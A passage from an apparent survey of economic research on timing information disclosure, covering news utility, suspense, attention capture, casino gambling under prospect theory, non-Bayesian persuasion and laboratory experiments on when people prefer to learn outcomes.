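The difference μ′(0⁺) − μ′(1 − v) is what a winner gains, per unit of good news, from keeping a little of it for later. The winner gains because the late piece is small and feeling rises most steeply near zero. The remaining terms concern the few losers who become almost certain that they have won, and who get μ(1 − v) + μ(−1) instead of μ(−v). Both effects shrink in proportion to the doubt that the early message leaves, so neither becomes negligible relative to the other.

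With straight lines, the left side becomes (1 − v)(1 − λ). This is negative whenever losses count for more than gains, which matches the earlier result. With square roots, or any similar power function, μ is infinitely steep at zero, so the condition holds for every level of loss aversion. But the improvement can be small. If losses weigh ten times as much as gains, a single announcement about the even-chance ticket gives −3.18, and an early message that either rules out a win or raises its chance to 97 percent improves on that by about 0.04.

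Duraj and He also study a quadratic function, for which good news of size x gives utility αₚx − βₚx² and bad news of size x gives −(αₙx − βₙx²). The condition holds whenever αₙ − αₚ < βₙ + βₚ. The left side is the kink at zero, which measures loss aversion for small news, and the right side is the total curvature. A single announcement is therefore not the best schedule if the curvature is larger than the kink.

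These results use the change in expected utility. Kőszegi and Rabin mainly used a different measure that compares the old and new distributions of outcomes percentile by percentile. With only two possible outcomes, diminishing sensitivity has no effect on that measure, and a loss-averse receiver still wants one announcement. Duraj and He prove that with three or more outcomes, a single announcement is never best under the percentile measure if the receiver has diminishing sensitivity to gains.

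### Finding the best schedule by working backwards

The sender finds the best schedule by repeating concavification for each period, starting with the last message before the result. For each belief this message might produce, the sender adds the receiver's reaction to the message and her expected reaction to the result. The sender then concavifies this total as a function of the new belief.

Suppose there are two periods, the odds are even, and the receiver has the square-root function with a loss weight of 1.5. The total is −1.061 if the message rules out a win and 0.371 if it raises the chance of a win to 0.66. The best straight line joins these two points and has a height of 0.024 at 0.5. The sender should therefore rule out a win with probability 0.24 and otherwise raise the chance to 0.66.

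With more periods, the sender works backward from the last one. The height of the concavified curve at the receiver's current belief is the value of entering a period with that belief, and the sender uses this value in place of the expected reaction to the result when solving the period before. This is harder than the prosecutor's problem because the receiver's reaction depends on her old belief as well as her new one, so each old belief has its own curve. But the sender never needs more messages in a period than there are states, whatever the shape of μ.

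Duraj and He solve the problem for five periods with the same receiver. If the ticket has won, her probability of winning rises along this path:

| Start | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.626 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 1 |

If the ticket has lost, she follows the same path until some random period, when she learns that she has lost. With these probabilities, the bad news is about equally likely to arrive in each of the five periods, so this schedule is almost identical to Bob's daily phone calls. It gives her 0.44 on average, compared with −0.18 from a single announcement.

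A winner would do better still with five equal rises of 0.1. The sender can't give her these while telling every loser the truth in the first period, because a receiver who heard no bad news in that period would know she had won and have no good news left to hear. So the sender must let some losers keep hoping for a while. Equal rises are possible if the sender reveals more of the losses early, but they give 0.42 on average, slightly less than the rising steps.

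For two periods and the quadratic function, Duraj and He give an exact formula for the size of the hopeful message. Let v be the belief before the message and c the ratio of the kink to the total curvature. The best belief p after the message satisfies cv − v² = (1 + c)p² − 2p³. With c = 0.5, the hopeful message should raise the belief from 0.1 to 0.71, from 0.25 to 0.68, and from 0.5 to 0.75.

The best target therefore first falls and then rises as the initial chance of winning increases. When a win is unlikely, most receivers will lose, and the sender does best to raise the hopes of a few of them by a lot, because a small hope followed by a small disappointment hurts a loss-averse receiver more than it pleases her. When a win is likely, the sender mainly wants to split the winner's good news evenly.

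### The kind friend who gives false hope

The best schedules require the sender to commit to them in advance. Suppose instead that the sender is a friend who knows the result, cares only about the receiver's total utility, and chooses each message as she goes. The receiver will learn the truth in the last period anyway.

Suppose a receiver with the square-root function and no loss aversion thinks her ticket has an even chance of winning. Her friend knows that it has lost and has one last opportunity to speak. The truth would give her −0.707. If the friend could raise her hopes to 0.8, she would get 0.548 now and −0.894 when she learned the result, for a total of −0.347. The friend therefore prefers to mislead her, even counting the later disappointment in full. Misleading her adds only 0.187 to that disappointment, because she would have been disappointed anyway.

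The receiver knows this, so she ignores hopeful messages in that period. The period before it then becomes the friend's last chance to be credible, and the same reasoning applies there and in every earlier period. Duraj and He prove that when the receiver weighs good and bad news equally and her sensitivity diminishes as the news gets bigger, every equilibrium leaves her exactly as well off as if the friend said nothing until the end.

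The friend and the receiver value the same thing, but the receiver updates beliefs based on the evidence, while the friend would like those beliefs to follow whatever path feels best. Duraj and He formalize this with an equivalent game in which the receiver earns a reward for accurate estimates in every period and the friend's payoff depends on how the estimates change.

Diminishing sensitivity creates this problem. If the receiver is loss-averse and her reactions are proportional to the size of the news, each unit of false hope raises her utility by one unit now and lowers it by λ > 1 units later, so the friend has no reason to mislead her. The best schedule is then a single announcement, which needs no commitment.

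### How strong loss aversion makes good news credible

With the square-root function, false hope that raises the receiver's belief from v to x is better for her than the truth if √(x − v) > λ(√x − √v). At even odds, this holds for every x as long as λ is below 1 + √2, or about 2.414. The friend would then always rather raise the receiver's hopes, so no hopeful message is credible. Above that level, large false hopes do the receiver more harm than good, and there is one belief at which the friend is indifferent between hope and truth.

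If λ is 3, that belief is 0.781. The friend can give a hopeful message to every winner and to 28 percent of losers, and tell the other losers the truth. The receiver can believe the message because the friend has nothing to gain by sending it more often. The table gives the receiver's average news utility when there are two periods and even odds.

| Loss weight λ | Silence until the end | Best without commitment | Best with commitment |
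|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.177 | −0.177 | 0.024 |
| 2.4 | −0.495 | −0.495 | −0.319 |
| 2.5 | −0.530 | −0.439 | −0.357 |
| 3 | −0.707 | −0.562 | −0.547 |

A receiver with a loss weight of 2.5 is better off than one with 2.4 if the friend can't commit, because only the more loss-averse receiver can trust good news. If the friend can commit, more loss aversion always makes the receiver worse off.

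In longer conversations, the friend sends several hopeful messages and must be indifferent at each one. Duraj and He give an example with the quadratic function in which the receiver's belief starts at one third. The indifference condition allows the belief to rise to 0.375, 0.438, 0.531, 0.672 and 0.883, but to no higher value short of certainty. The friend can therefore send at most five hopeful messages that the receiver believes, however many periods she has.

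The steps get larger because an extra bit of disappointment hurts the receiver less when her hopes are already higher, which is also why false hope is tempting. A false hope that left the friend indifferent at a belief of 0.4 would be too tempting at 0.5, so the next step must be larger to make the friend indifferent again. The best schedule with commitment also had growing steps, but there the sender chose them to please the receiver.

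### Sellers who choose when buyers hear

Duraj (2018), in *Mechanism Design with News Utility*, studies how sellers should time a sale or an auction when buyers have news utility. The buyers are loss-averse, react linearly to gains and to losses, and respond separately to news about the goods and news about their money. They foresee their own later behaviour. A seller can choose whether to leave time between a buyer agreeing to take part, making her choice or bid, and getting the outcome.

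Suppose a bidder who expected nothing joins an auction in which she has an even chance of winning an item worth 1, and she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. If she learns the result as soon as she bids, the news about the item is worth 0.5 to her on average, since losing leaves her where she was. If she learns the result later, she gains 0.5 when she bids because her hopes rise, but the result then brings an average loss of 0.25. The delay therefore halves the value of the news to 0.25. Uncertainty about her payment adds a similar loss.

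Duraj finds that a seller should never let buyers join and bid in one step and then make them wait for the outcome. Leaving no gaps between joining, bidding and learning the outcome is better, both when a seller faces one buyer and in an auction with similar bidders. This is the best policy when the seller doesn't know how loss-averse the buyer is and the buyer is equally loss-averse about goods and money.

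Delay can also make it harder for an organiser to get honest answers. When a group decides whether to build something for everyone's use, the efficient rule may fail if members are loss-averse and must wait for the decision, because some do better by misreporting what the project is worth to them. In large groups, this problem may disappear under certain conditions, because the decision becomes almost predictable and the wait brings little news.

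In auctions, a seller can sometimes gain by leaving a gap in time between joining and bidding, and another after the bidding. A bidder who joins and bids at the same moment feels the loss of the money she expects to pay, which lowers her bid. If she joins earlier, she has already felt that loss by the time she bids, so she no longer takes it into account. But she foresees this when she decides whether to take part, so the seller must make joining more attractive. In an example from Duraj, the two gaps raise revenue when every bidder values the item above anything she could get elsewhere and bidders are strongly averse to losing money. If that aversion is weak enough, the seller may do best with no gaps.

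## How far control over disclosure can change a choice

A sender can attach a different disclosure schedule to each option. Suppose a receiver chooses between tickets A and B, and the sender wants her to take A. The receiver adds the value she places on each ticket's schedule to its expected payoff, and takes A if its total is at least as high as B's. The sender therefore does best to give A the schedule the receiver values most and B the schedule she values least.

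She then takes A as long as B's payoff exceeds A's by no more than the difference between the highest and lowest schedule values the sender can produce. That difference is the largest payoff gap that disclosure can overcome. This limit is an original derivation, but the schedule values in it come from published models.

### The largest gap that schedules can close

The limit is easiest to calculate for a receiver who enjoys suspense. Suppose both tickets have even odds, the sender must reveal the result by period T, and the receiver has the square-root function. In the model of Ely and colleagues, she gets √(T/2) of suspense from the best schedule, which resolves the uncertainty evenly over the periods, and √(1/2) from the worst, which resolves it in a single announcement. The limit is therefore √(T/2) − √(1/2), which is 0.29 for two periods and 1.53 for ten.

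With ten periods, this receiver would take a ticket with a worthless prize over one with a prize of 3, since their expected payoffs differ by only 1.5. Few people would do that. The calculation assumes she values a unit of suspense as much as a unit of payoff. She might give up only k units of payoff for it, which would make the limit k times as large. If the prizes are 1 and 1.05, the expected payoffs differ by 0.025, so the sender can change her choice only if k is at least 0.085 with two periods or 0.016 with ten. The theory doesn't determine k, which has to be estimated from data, such as data from video games.

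The limit grows with the number of periods, T, only because the model counts each period's suspense separately. If we divide total suspense by √T, as Ely and colleagues suggest, the limit becomes 0.707(1 − 1/√T), which is 0.21 for two periods, 0.48 for ten, and always below 0.707.

The same calculation works for the other kinds of receiver, again with even odds and a prize of 1.

| Receiver | Best schedule | Worst schedule | Limit |
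|---|---|---|---|
| Wants early answers, φ(x) = x² | Announcement at once: 0.707 | Announcement at the end: 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Enjoys suspense, ten periods | Even division: 2.24 | Single announcement: 0.707 | 1.53 |
| Straight-line news utility, losses count twice, 100 periods | Single announcement: −0.25 | Most surprising schedule: about −2 | About 1.75 |
| Square-root news utility, loss weight 1.5, five periods | Good news in pieces: 0.44 | Bad news in pieces: −1.16 | At least 1.60 |

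The limit for the first receiver is the timing premium, measured as a difference instead of a share of the prize. It doesn't grow with the number of periods, because she values the ticket at between 0.5 and 0.707 whatever the schedule.

The third receiver most prefers to hear a result all at once, so the sender influences her almost entirely by making B unpleasant. If the sender threatens to release B's result in a hundred small pieces, she may choose A even though B pays much more. That leaves her worse off than if the sender had announced both results at once. The sender influences the suspense-lover in the opposite way, by offering a schedule she likes better.

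The sender needs control over both schedules to reach the limit. If someone else sets B's, the sender can only give A the best schedule against it. The limit also depends on how uncertain the outcome is. With a 10 percent chance of winning, the suspense limit for two periods falls from 0.29 to about 0.18, and it is zero if the receiver already knows the result. However, the limit applies to each choice separately, so the receiver's total loss can be far larger if the sender influences many choices.

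### Making someone wait for a useful answer

A sender can also influence whether a receiver stays to hear an answer or leaves without it, because the sender controls when the answer comes. Streaming services and social media platforms want people to stay because advertisers pay for their users' time. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Attention Capture* (2022) works out how long a sender can hold a receiver who gives up something for every period of attention and can leave whenever she likes. In the main model, she wants the answer only because it helps her make a decision.

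Suppose a receiver has to guess which of two equally likely states is true. A correct guess is worth 1, and each minute of attention lowers her payoff by 0.05. If she guesses now, she gets 0.5 on average. Learning the answer would raise this to 1, so the longest average wait that any schedule can get from her is ten minutes. After that wait she gets 0.5 overall, the same as if she had guessed at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that every schedule that is best for the sender leaves the receiver with no gain, even if the sender gains far more from her attention than she loses by giving it.

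Many schedules produce an average wait of ten minutes. The sender could give the answer at minute ten, or give it with probability 0.1 at the end of every minute. It could also show three-minute adverts, giving the answer after each one with probability 0.3 and showing another if it doesn't. The sender should fix the time of the answer if each extra minute is worth less to it than the one before, and make the time as random as possible if each is worth more.

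Randomly timed answers can keep people waiting so long that they would have been better off leaving immediately. Under the one-in-ten schedule, about 4 percent of receivers are still waiting after half an hour. Waiting has by then lost each of them 1.5, three times what the answer was worth to them at the start. Staying is reasonable at every point, though, because they can't recover the time already spent and the answer is still, on average, ten minutes away.

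Marketing researchers often study viewers who ignore an advert at first, respond strongly after several exposures and then tire of it. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the best schedule for a sender facing such viewers starts with a period in which the answer may arrive at a random time. If it hasn't arrived by the end of that period, the sender reveals nothing for a while, ten minutes in this example, and then gives the answer for certain.

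These results rely on the fact that the sender can reproduce the stopping times of any schedule with only two kinds of message, the full answer and "not yet". The sender can replace every message after which the receiver would stop with the full answer, which makes waiting more attractive. It can also merge all the messages after which she would continue into a single "not yet". Her belief after that message is an average of her beliefs after the original ones, so guessing now is worth no more to her than before. She therefore stops at the same times as before.

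The sender can also lengthen the wait by making the receiver less sure. Suppose she starts 80 percent sure of one state, so the answer is worth only 0.2, or four minutes of waiting. A sender that likes randomness should give 70 percent of such receivers the answer in the first minute. It can choose whom to tell so that the other 30 percent now think the two states equally likely and will wait ten more minutes on average. The overall average is still four minutes, but the waits vary much more. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that with two states and two possible guesses, the best schedule always moves the receiver straight to the belief at which the answer is worth most.

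### Why this sender needs no promise

A sender who promises an answer at minute ten has a reason to break that promise, because the receiver will still be as unsure then as she was at the start, and the sender could keep her waiting another ten minutes. Storytellers who maximise surprise and friends who want to spare someone bad news face the same temptation, and they are worse off because they cannot commit.

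Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a sender who wants attention loses nothing by being unable to commit to future disclosures. It can release the answer gradually, so that learning the rest is always worth exactly the cost of the remaining wait to the receiver. In the example, she is 55 percent sure of one state after one minute, 70 percent sure after four and 95 percent sure after nine. By then the full answer is worth only 0.05 to her, so the sender can hold her for at most one more minute and has no reason to withhold the answer after that. Because it can't make her forget what she has learned, it can't start the wait again.

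She still waits ten minutes and gains nothing overall. The gradual schedule only moves the benefit earlier to make the sender's behaviour predictable, though it looks more generous than ten minutes of silence.

### Keeping someone watching for its own sake

Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a viewer who has no use for the answer and watches for the suspense. She stops watching when the suspense she expects is no longer worth her time, as a fan might when one team takes an unbeatable lead.

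With the square-root function, a viewer who values her time at 0.1 per period needs an expected squared movement of 0.01 in each period to keep watching. At even odds the total is 0.5, so the sender can keep her watching for 50 periods. She gets 5 units of suspense and gives up time worth 5 units. Among schedules of exactly 50 periods, she would like this one best because it divides the movement evenly, but 50 periods is far too long for her. If she could choose the length, she would pick 12 or 13 periods and gain about 1.25 units after subtracting the value of her time.

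A sender that likes randomness should instead reveal the result with probability 0.02 in each period and otherwise leave the agent's belief at 0.5. This gives the same suspense per period and lasts 50 periods on average.

Making attention less burdensome matters more to this sender than to one with a useful answer to give. If each minute becomes half as burdensome, a receiver who needs the answer will wait twice as long, but the suspense-lover will watch four times as long, because she needs only a quarter of the movement in her beliefs each period to get half the suspense.

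### Influencing the decision as well as the wait

Some senders care what the receiver decides as well as how long she stays. A shopping site, for example, earns advertising money while people browse and commissions when they buy. These aims conflict because the messages that are best for persuasion are worth little to the receiver, so they give her little reason to stay.

The prosecutor's investigation is an extreme case because it leaves the judge exactly as well off as no investigation, so she wouldn't wait even a minute for it. If waiting lowers her payoff by 0.05 a day and he wants her to wait two days, his report must raise her payoff by 0.1. He can do this by proving some defendants guilty, instead of leaving her only 50 percent sure about everyone she convicts. His conviction rate then falls from 60 to 50 percent. Each extra day lowers it by another 5 percentage points, and to get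 her to wait six days he has to tell her the whole truth.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a sender whose total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the decision and the wait should never mix the two aims over time. With two states and two actions, it should either maximise attention and eventually reveal the truth, or send one persuasive message at a fixed date. A prosecutor who values every day of the trial equally should draw it out as long as possible if a day is worth more than 0.05 of a conviction to him, and otherwise report as soon as he can.

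*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2026) allows the value of each decision to change over time. Suppose publicity makes a conviction more valuable to a prosecutor the longer the trial lasts. He then gains from late convictions and early acquittals, so he should search for proof of innocence. A prosecutor who also wants convictions, but gains more from delay when it ends in a plea bargain, should instead search for proof of guilt and accept the plea if he finds none.

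To illustrate the first case, suppose a judge must rule on 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty, and each day she waits to rule on a defendant loses her a hundredth of the value of a just verdict. The prosecutor immediately clears 40 innocent defendants, which leaves 60 who are equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Over the next 20 days he looks for proof of innocence and finds it for about 11 more. The judge convicts the other 49, including all 30 who are guilty. She gets 81 verdicts right, 11 more than if she had acquitted everybody on the first day, but the delay cancels out that gain.

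The prosecutor should start clearing people immediately if each extra day of delay is worth at least as much to him as the last. If each extra day is worth less than the last, Koh and colleagues show that he should first hold everyone for a while, using what they call plot twists. For ten days the judge's belief moves along a low path or a high path, occasionally jumping between them, and she has no reason to give a verdict on either. After ten days she is certain that 50 defendants are innocent and thinks each of the others is 60 percent likely to be guilty.

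These twists keep the judge waiting because each one leaves her exactly indifferent between deciding now and hearing more, not because she enjoys them. They also remove the prosecutor's temptation to break his word later. Koh and colleagues prove that attitudes to delay determine whether this stage appears in much more general problems too.

Timing can also influence an ordinary receiver when the state keeps changing. In *Timely Information for Strategic Persuasion* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2025), the receiver tracks a state that switches between 0 and 1, and the sender wants her estimate to be 1 as much of the time as possible. The sender can only choose when to update her, and it has a limited number of updates. It might check the state again soon after reporting a 0 but wait longer after reporting a 1. Its influence is limited because she will stop following its messages if they mislead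 her too often. *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* (2026) extends the model to many sources and to several receivers with different biases.

### Gamblers who do not foresee their own choices

The limit on what schedules can overturn assumes that the receiver sticks to her plan. Some agents don't, and casinos benefit. A casino controls how a gambler's final result unfolds from bet to bet, and the gambler decides after each bet whether to continue.

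*A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2012) studies a gambler who follows prospect theory. According to *Optimal exit time from casino gambling* (Hu, 2016), the casino in this model offers up to five bets, each of which wins or loses $1, and the gambler can leave after any bet. She judges a strategy by her total gain or loss on leaving. In prospect theory, people give small probabilities too much weight, which makes the gambler's plans in this model inconsistent over time.

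Suppose the gambler is offered three fair $1 bets in a row. She counts losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains and treats a probability p as if it were √p/(√p + √(1 − p))², so a one-in-eight chance counts as 0.21 and an even chance as 0.35. She would refuse a single bet. But planning to play until her first loss gives her a one-in-eight chance of winning $3 and limits her loss to $1. That plan is worth 0.16 to her, so she enters.

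Suppose she wins the first bet. She had planned to keep playing, but three wins in a row now have a one-in-four chance, which she overweights much less, so she would rather leave with her dollar. She had planned to leave if she lost the first bet, but leaving then means accepting a certain loss of $1, so she would rather play on.

| Result | Chance under her plan | Chance in practice |
|---|---|---|
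| Wins $3 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Wins $1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Breaks even | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Loses $1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Loses $3 | 0 | 1/8 |

At entry, she would have valued the distribution she actually gets at −0.69 and refused it. A gambler who foresees this stays out, unless she can bind herself to the plan, for example by asking a friend to take her home after her first loss. Barberis likewise finds that behaviour depends on whether the gambler is aware of the inconsistency.

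The problem can be worse when there is no closing time. Ebert and Strack found that a naive prospect-theory investor in a continuous-time model never stops gambling. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that such an investor may stop if also allowed to randomise between stopping and continuing. *Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2019) studies gamblers who commit to a plan in advance, and finds that the best plan approaches leaving after losses, leaving after gains, or never leaving, depending on their preferences.

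The casino only has to let the gambler reconsider after every bet. It doesn't need to lie about the odds or rely on her enjoying suspense.

### Other sources, filters and fixed rules

All the limits so far assume that the sender is the receiver's only source. A rival can add information but can't remove any, so it mainly weakens senders who withhold. If the receiver who would wait ten minutes for an answer can get the same answer elsewhere in four, the first sender can hold her for at most four minutes on average. Two platforms that have the same answer and want attention equally could keep offering shorter waits than each other until the wait was close to zero.

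Rival sources of information can also ruin a schedule that the receiver likes. If a friend reveals the result of a ten-period match after two periods, the suspense-lover gets 0.45 of the 2.24 she expected. She and the sender both want to avoid the leak, so she will stay away from the news. Koh and colleagues mention work by Bizzotto and colleagues on persuading an agent to wait while public signals arrive. Dworczak and Pavan characterised the best signal for a sender who doesn't know what else the receiver might learn.

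A receiver can also put off receiving information until she is ready. In Duraj and He's example, Ann's email filter turns any disclosure schedule into a single late announcement. The effect of such a filter depends on what she dislikes.

| Receiver | Limit without a filter | Limit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wants early answers, φ(x) = x² | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Enjoys suspense, ten periods | 1.53 | 1.53 |
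| Straight-line news utility, losses count twice, 100 periods | About 1.75 | 0 |
| Square-root news utility, loss weight 1.5, five periods | At least 1.60 | 0.62 |

The filter fully protects the third receiver, who wants a single announcement and can now always get one. It cuts the sender's influence over the fourth by more than half, because the sender can no longer threaten her with bad news in pieces. It doesn't help a receiver who wants to know sooner, because a filter can delay news but can't speed it up. The filter protects a receiver only while she leaves it on, so she loses that protection if she checks her email on Wednesday.

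The judge may do better still by fixing her response in advance. The prosecutor got 60 convictions out of 100 because she convicted at a probability of guilt of 0.5. If she could bind herself to convict only at 0.9, he would have to meet that standard and would get 33 convictions, 30 of them correct. She would then get 97 verdicts right instead of 70. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes the sender's usual advantage as that of making the first proposal, and points out that a receiver who can commit to a rule for her actions gains that advantage instead.

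In *Communicating About Endogenous Issues* (2026), the receiver can use only simple decision rules. A sender who can commit gains only the ability to select among the equilibria, while a receiver who can commit is strictly better off in almost every case. But the receiver's rule is hard to keep. Suppose a judge has a rule that requires more than 80 percent certainty to convict. When she faces a defendant who is 80 percent likely to be guilty, convicting is still the better decision, and a prosecutor who expects her to break the rule will give her no stronger evidence.

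### Not knowing what the receiver wants

A sender needs to know the receiver's preferences to choose the best signal, but it may be slightly wrong about them. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) ask in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* when a tiny error can cause a large loss.

In one example, a job candidate chooses her referees and so controls what a recruiter learns about her. She is qualified with probability 0.5. A rejection is worth 0 to her, a short contract 0.1 and a long contract 1. The recruiter wants to reject her if she is unqualified, and is almost indifferent between the two contracts if she is qualified. If he slightly prefers the long contract, she should choose referees who reveal whether she is qualified, which gives her 0.5 on average. If he slightly prefers the short one, he will never offer the long one, and she gets less than 0.1 on average whichever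 referees she chooses.

If she doesn't know which way he leans, her best choice depends on how she deals with that uncertainty. To protect herself against the worst case, she should choose referees who leave him 75 percent sure of her whenever they don't rule her out. He then offers a short contract two thirds of the time, which is worth 0.067 to her. But if he was willing to offer a long contract, this cautious policy loses her more than 0.4. Revealing the truth loses her less than 0.02 if he is not willing, so to minimise her regret she should not choose the cautious policy.

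Such cases are rare. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that almost all persuasion problems with finitely many states and actions are robust to small errors of this kind. If the judge's threshold is 0.51 instead of 0.5, a prosecutor who allows for it still gets a conviction 59 percent of the time. They also show that a problem is robust to small errors about preferences exactly when it doesn't matter how the receiver breaks ties.

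These results cover small errors about receivers with ordinary preferences. A sender that relies on schedule value can make a much larger error, because it may not know whether the receiver wants news early or late. An immediate announcement makes the even-chance ticket more attractive to the receiver with φ(x) = x² and less attractive to the one with φ(x) = √x. Both receivers value the ticket equally if the announcement comes at the end, so a cautious sender will announce then and lose its influence.

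The sender can often avoid this problem by letting the receiver pick the date. If the choice is free, she has no reason to misstate her preference, and both kinds of receiver then value the ticket as highly as they can. But the sender also learns from her choice what to charge her for next time.

### Receivers who do not follow Bayes' rule

Receivers who process evidence badly give the sender further opportunities. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, study a receiver who likes to expect good outcomes. He shifts his beliefs towards them, but suffers more psychologically the further he moves from the correct belief.

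Suppose a broker wants to sell an asset that pays 2 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise, and the client can keep a sure 1 instead. An ordinary client buys if the chance of success is at least 0.5. If one unit of the psychological cost offsets one unit of expected payoff, a wishful client buys at about 0.27 or above. With a true chance of 0.2, the broker can sell to 74 percent of wishful clients, compared with 40 percent of ordinary ones.

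The same habit makes it harder to persuade people to be careful. Suppose staying healthy without treatment is worth 1, falling ill is worth 0, and a preventive treatment guarantees 0.8. An ordinary patient accepts the treatment if she is told her risk is at least 20 percent, but a wishful one must be told it is at least 29 percent. A health agency whose patients face a 10 percent risk could persuade half of the ordinary patients and about a third of the wishful ones. Augias and Barreto suggest this could help explain why information campaigns often fail to increase preventive care.

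Sequence can also matter for such receivers. For a Bayesian who acts once, at the end, spreading evidence over time changes nothing. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, shows that this remains true for another receiver in every persuasion problem exactly when her updating is *divisible*, meaning that she reaches the same belief whether she processes several signals together or one at a time. Her updating can still be divisible if she consistently gives new evidence too much or too little weight but treats her earlier beliefs correctly.

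Kobayashi's main example is base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to what they believed before. Suppose the judge takes the square root of her earlier odds of guilt every time she gets a report, and then applies the new evidence correctly. If her prior is 0.3, the prosecutor can get 76 percent of defendants convicted in one round. If he first gives her a report with no content, her belief drifts from 0.3 to 0.40, and he can then get 87 percent convicted with a second report. More empty reports would bring her belief closer to 0.5 and the conviction rate closer to 100 percent.

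Azrieli and Das focus on the opposite error, in which people change their beliefs too little in response to evidence. Suppose the judge's new belief is always halfway between her old one and the correct one. Conclusive proof of guilt then moves her only from 0.3 to 0.65, so if she required 0.9 to convict, no single report could persuade her. But if the prosecutor repeats the proof twice, she moves to 0.825 and then to 0.91, and convicts.

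The sender can also gain by investigating again, because this judge never rules anything out. If she convicts once she thinks guilt is 50 percent likely, the best single investigation gets 43 of 100 defendants convicted and proves the other 57 innocent. She still thinks each of the 57 has a 15 percent chance of being guilty. Because of this doubt, a second investigation can get about two more of these innocent defendants convicted.

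Later rounds add less and less, and this approach never produces more than about 45 convictions. Azrieli and Das prove that the sender's power over receivers with the bias they study remains limited no matter how many rounds it has. They contrast this with a result by Levy and colleagues that a sender can give receivers who treat related signals as independent any beliefs it likes in each state.

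## What experiments and field data show about people

A sender can influence people through disclosure schedules only if people care about the schedule even when they can't use the information. Economists test this by giving participants a chance of a small prize and letting them choose how they find out whether they won. Nothing they learn can change the result, so a receiver who cared only about the prize would switch to any other schedule for a cent.

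### Whether people want to know early

*Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information* (Nielsen, 2020) presented such choices in two ways. In one, the outcome already existed and participants chose what to learn about it, as with a sealed test result. In the other, they chose between lotteries that would be drawn in stages. Participants wanted to know early in the first case and would pay for information, but they wanted to know late in the second and would pay to avoid it. A Kreps–Porteus agent couldn't do this, because its preferences depend only on the chances at each date.

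The first of three experiments in *Timing and skewness of information revelation*, by Diecidue, Langer and colleagues, ruled out the obvious explanation, that people feel differently about a result that already exists. In the last, participants wanted early information in both versions, so the wish for delay that Nielsen found may depend on how the researcher presents the lottery.

Participants also differ in when they want uncertainty to resolve. Gul and colleagues describe an experiment by Zimmermann in which participants won if three dice added up to more than a threshold. When asked how they wanted the dice thrown, 45 percent chose all three on the first day, 31 percent one a day for three days, and 24 percent all three on the last day.

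Nielsen found no aversion to gradual news in either version, although a loss-averse receiver who reacts in proportion to the size of the news should want a single announcement. But *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* reports that most participants chose to learn an uncertain value gradually and an uncertain probability all at once, whether they stood to gain or to lose. The paper suggests that people care about how they process information as well as what they believe along the way. If so, some choices between schedules may show only which one people find easier to follow.

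### Choosing when to open a box

The three closed boxes that separate the Kreps–Porteus model from its rivals come from an experiment that Gul and colleagues published in 2025. Each of 125 students at the University of Maryland picked one of three boxes, knowing that either one or two of them held $10. In two of the four problems, the experimenters opened the boxes a minute apart, and the student chose whether her box came first or last. In the other two, they opened all the boxes together, either immediately or after two minutes. Everyone stayed the full two minutes whatever they chose.

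The table shows the choices of students who had a strict preference.

| Problem | Chose the immediate answer | Chose the slower answer |
|---|---|---|
| One prize, boxes opened one at a time | 39% | 61% |
| Two prizes, boxes opened one at a time | 59% | 41% |
| One prize, boxes opened together | 66% | 34% |
| Two prizes, boxes opened together | 65% | 35% |

Most students wanted the answer early, except when the slower route offered either mild encouragement or one decisive piece of bad news. Duraj and He's receiver with diminishing sensitivity would switch between the first two problems, as the majority did, while the suspense, surprise and Kreps–Porteus models rule out that switch. But that receiver wouldn't care when a single announcement came, whereas about two thirds of these students wanted it early.

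Only 12 percent of the students matched the majority in all four problems. Another 19 percent always wanted the answer early, 11 percent always wanted it late, and 16 percent never cared. In the two one-at-a-time problems, about two thirds of all the students made the same choice both times, as the Kreps–Porteus model requires. Another 21 percent took the gradual route with one prize and the immediate answer with two, and 6 percent did the reverse.

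### Remembering the best and worst moments

Gul and colleagues explain the majority's choices with *peak-trough utility*. Its starting point is a finding by Fredrickson and Kahneman that people judge a past experience by its most extreme moments and neglect how long it lasted. If xₜ is the chance of winning at date t and there are N dates, the utility of a belief path is

((1 − θₕ − θₗ)/N) Σ v(xₜ) + θₕ v(highest x) + θₗ v(lowest x).

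The function v rises from 0 to 1, and a convex v makes the agent want answers early. The weight θₕ applies to the best moment on the path and θₗ to the worst. If both weights are zero and v is linear, the agent is an ordinary receiver.

With one prize, a student's chance starts at 1/3. If she opens her own box first, it either jumps to 1 or drops to 0. If she opens it last, an empty first box raises her chance to 1/2, so she may have a more hopeful moment even if she then loses. Her lowest chance is the same in both orders. With two prizes, her highest chance is the same in both orders, but opening her own box last can lower her chance from 2/3 to 1/2 before she wins. A student who enjoys high points therefore has a reason to open her own box last only when there is one prize.

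For example, a student with v(x) = x^1.1, θₕ = 0.2 and θₗ = 0 makes the majority's choice in all four problems. In units of the $10 prize, she prefers the gradual route by about 5 cents when there is one prize and the immediate answer by about 6 cents when there are two. When the boxes open together, she prefers the immediate answer by 9 cents with one prize and 7 cents with two.

The model's success here isn't an independent test, because Gul and colleagues say their experiment inspired the theory. The model also has an adjustable curve and two adjustable weights, which would let it fit many other patterns of choice.

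### Rare good news and rare bad news

Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023), in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, studied which kind of partial answer people prefer. In their first experiment, 700 participants had an even chance of winning $10, decided by a die that the experimenter had rolled and hidden under a cup. Each participant used a computer to choose between two kinds of clue, saw the clue, and then worked on unrelated questions for about 30 minutes until somebody lifted the cup.

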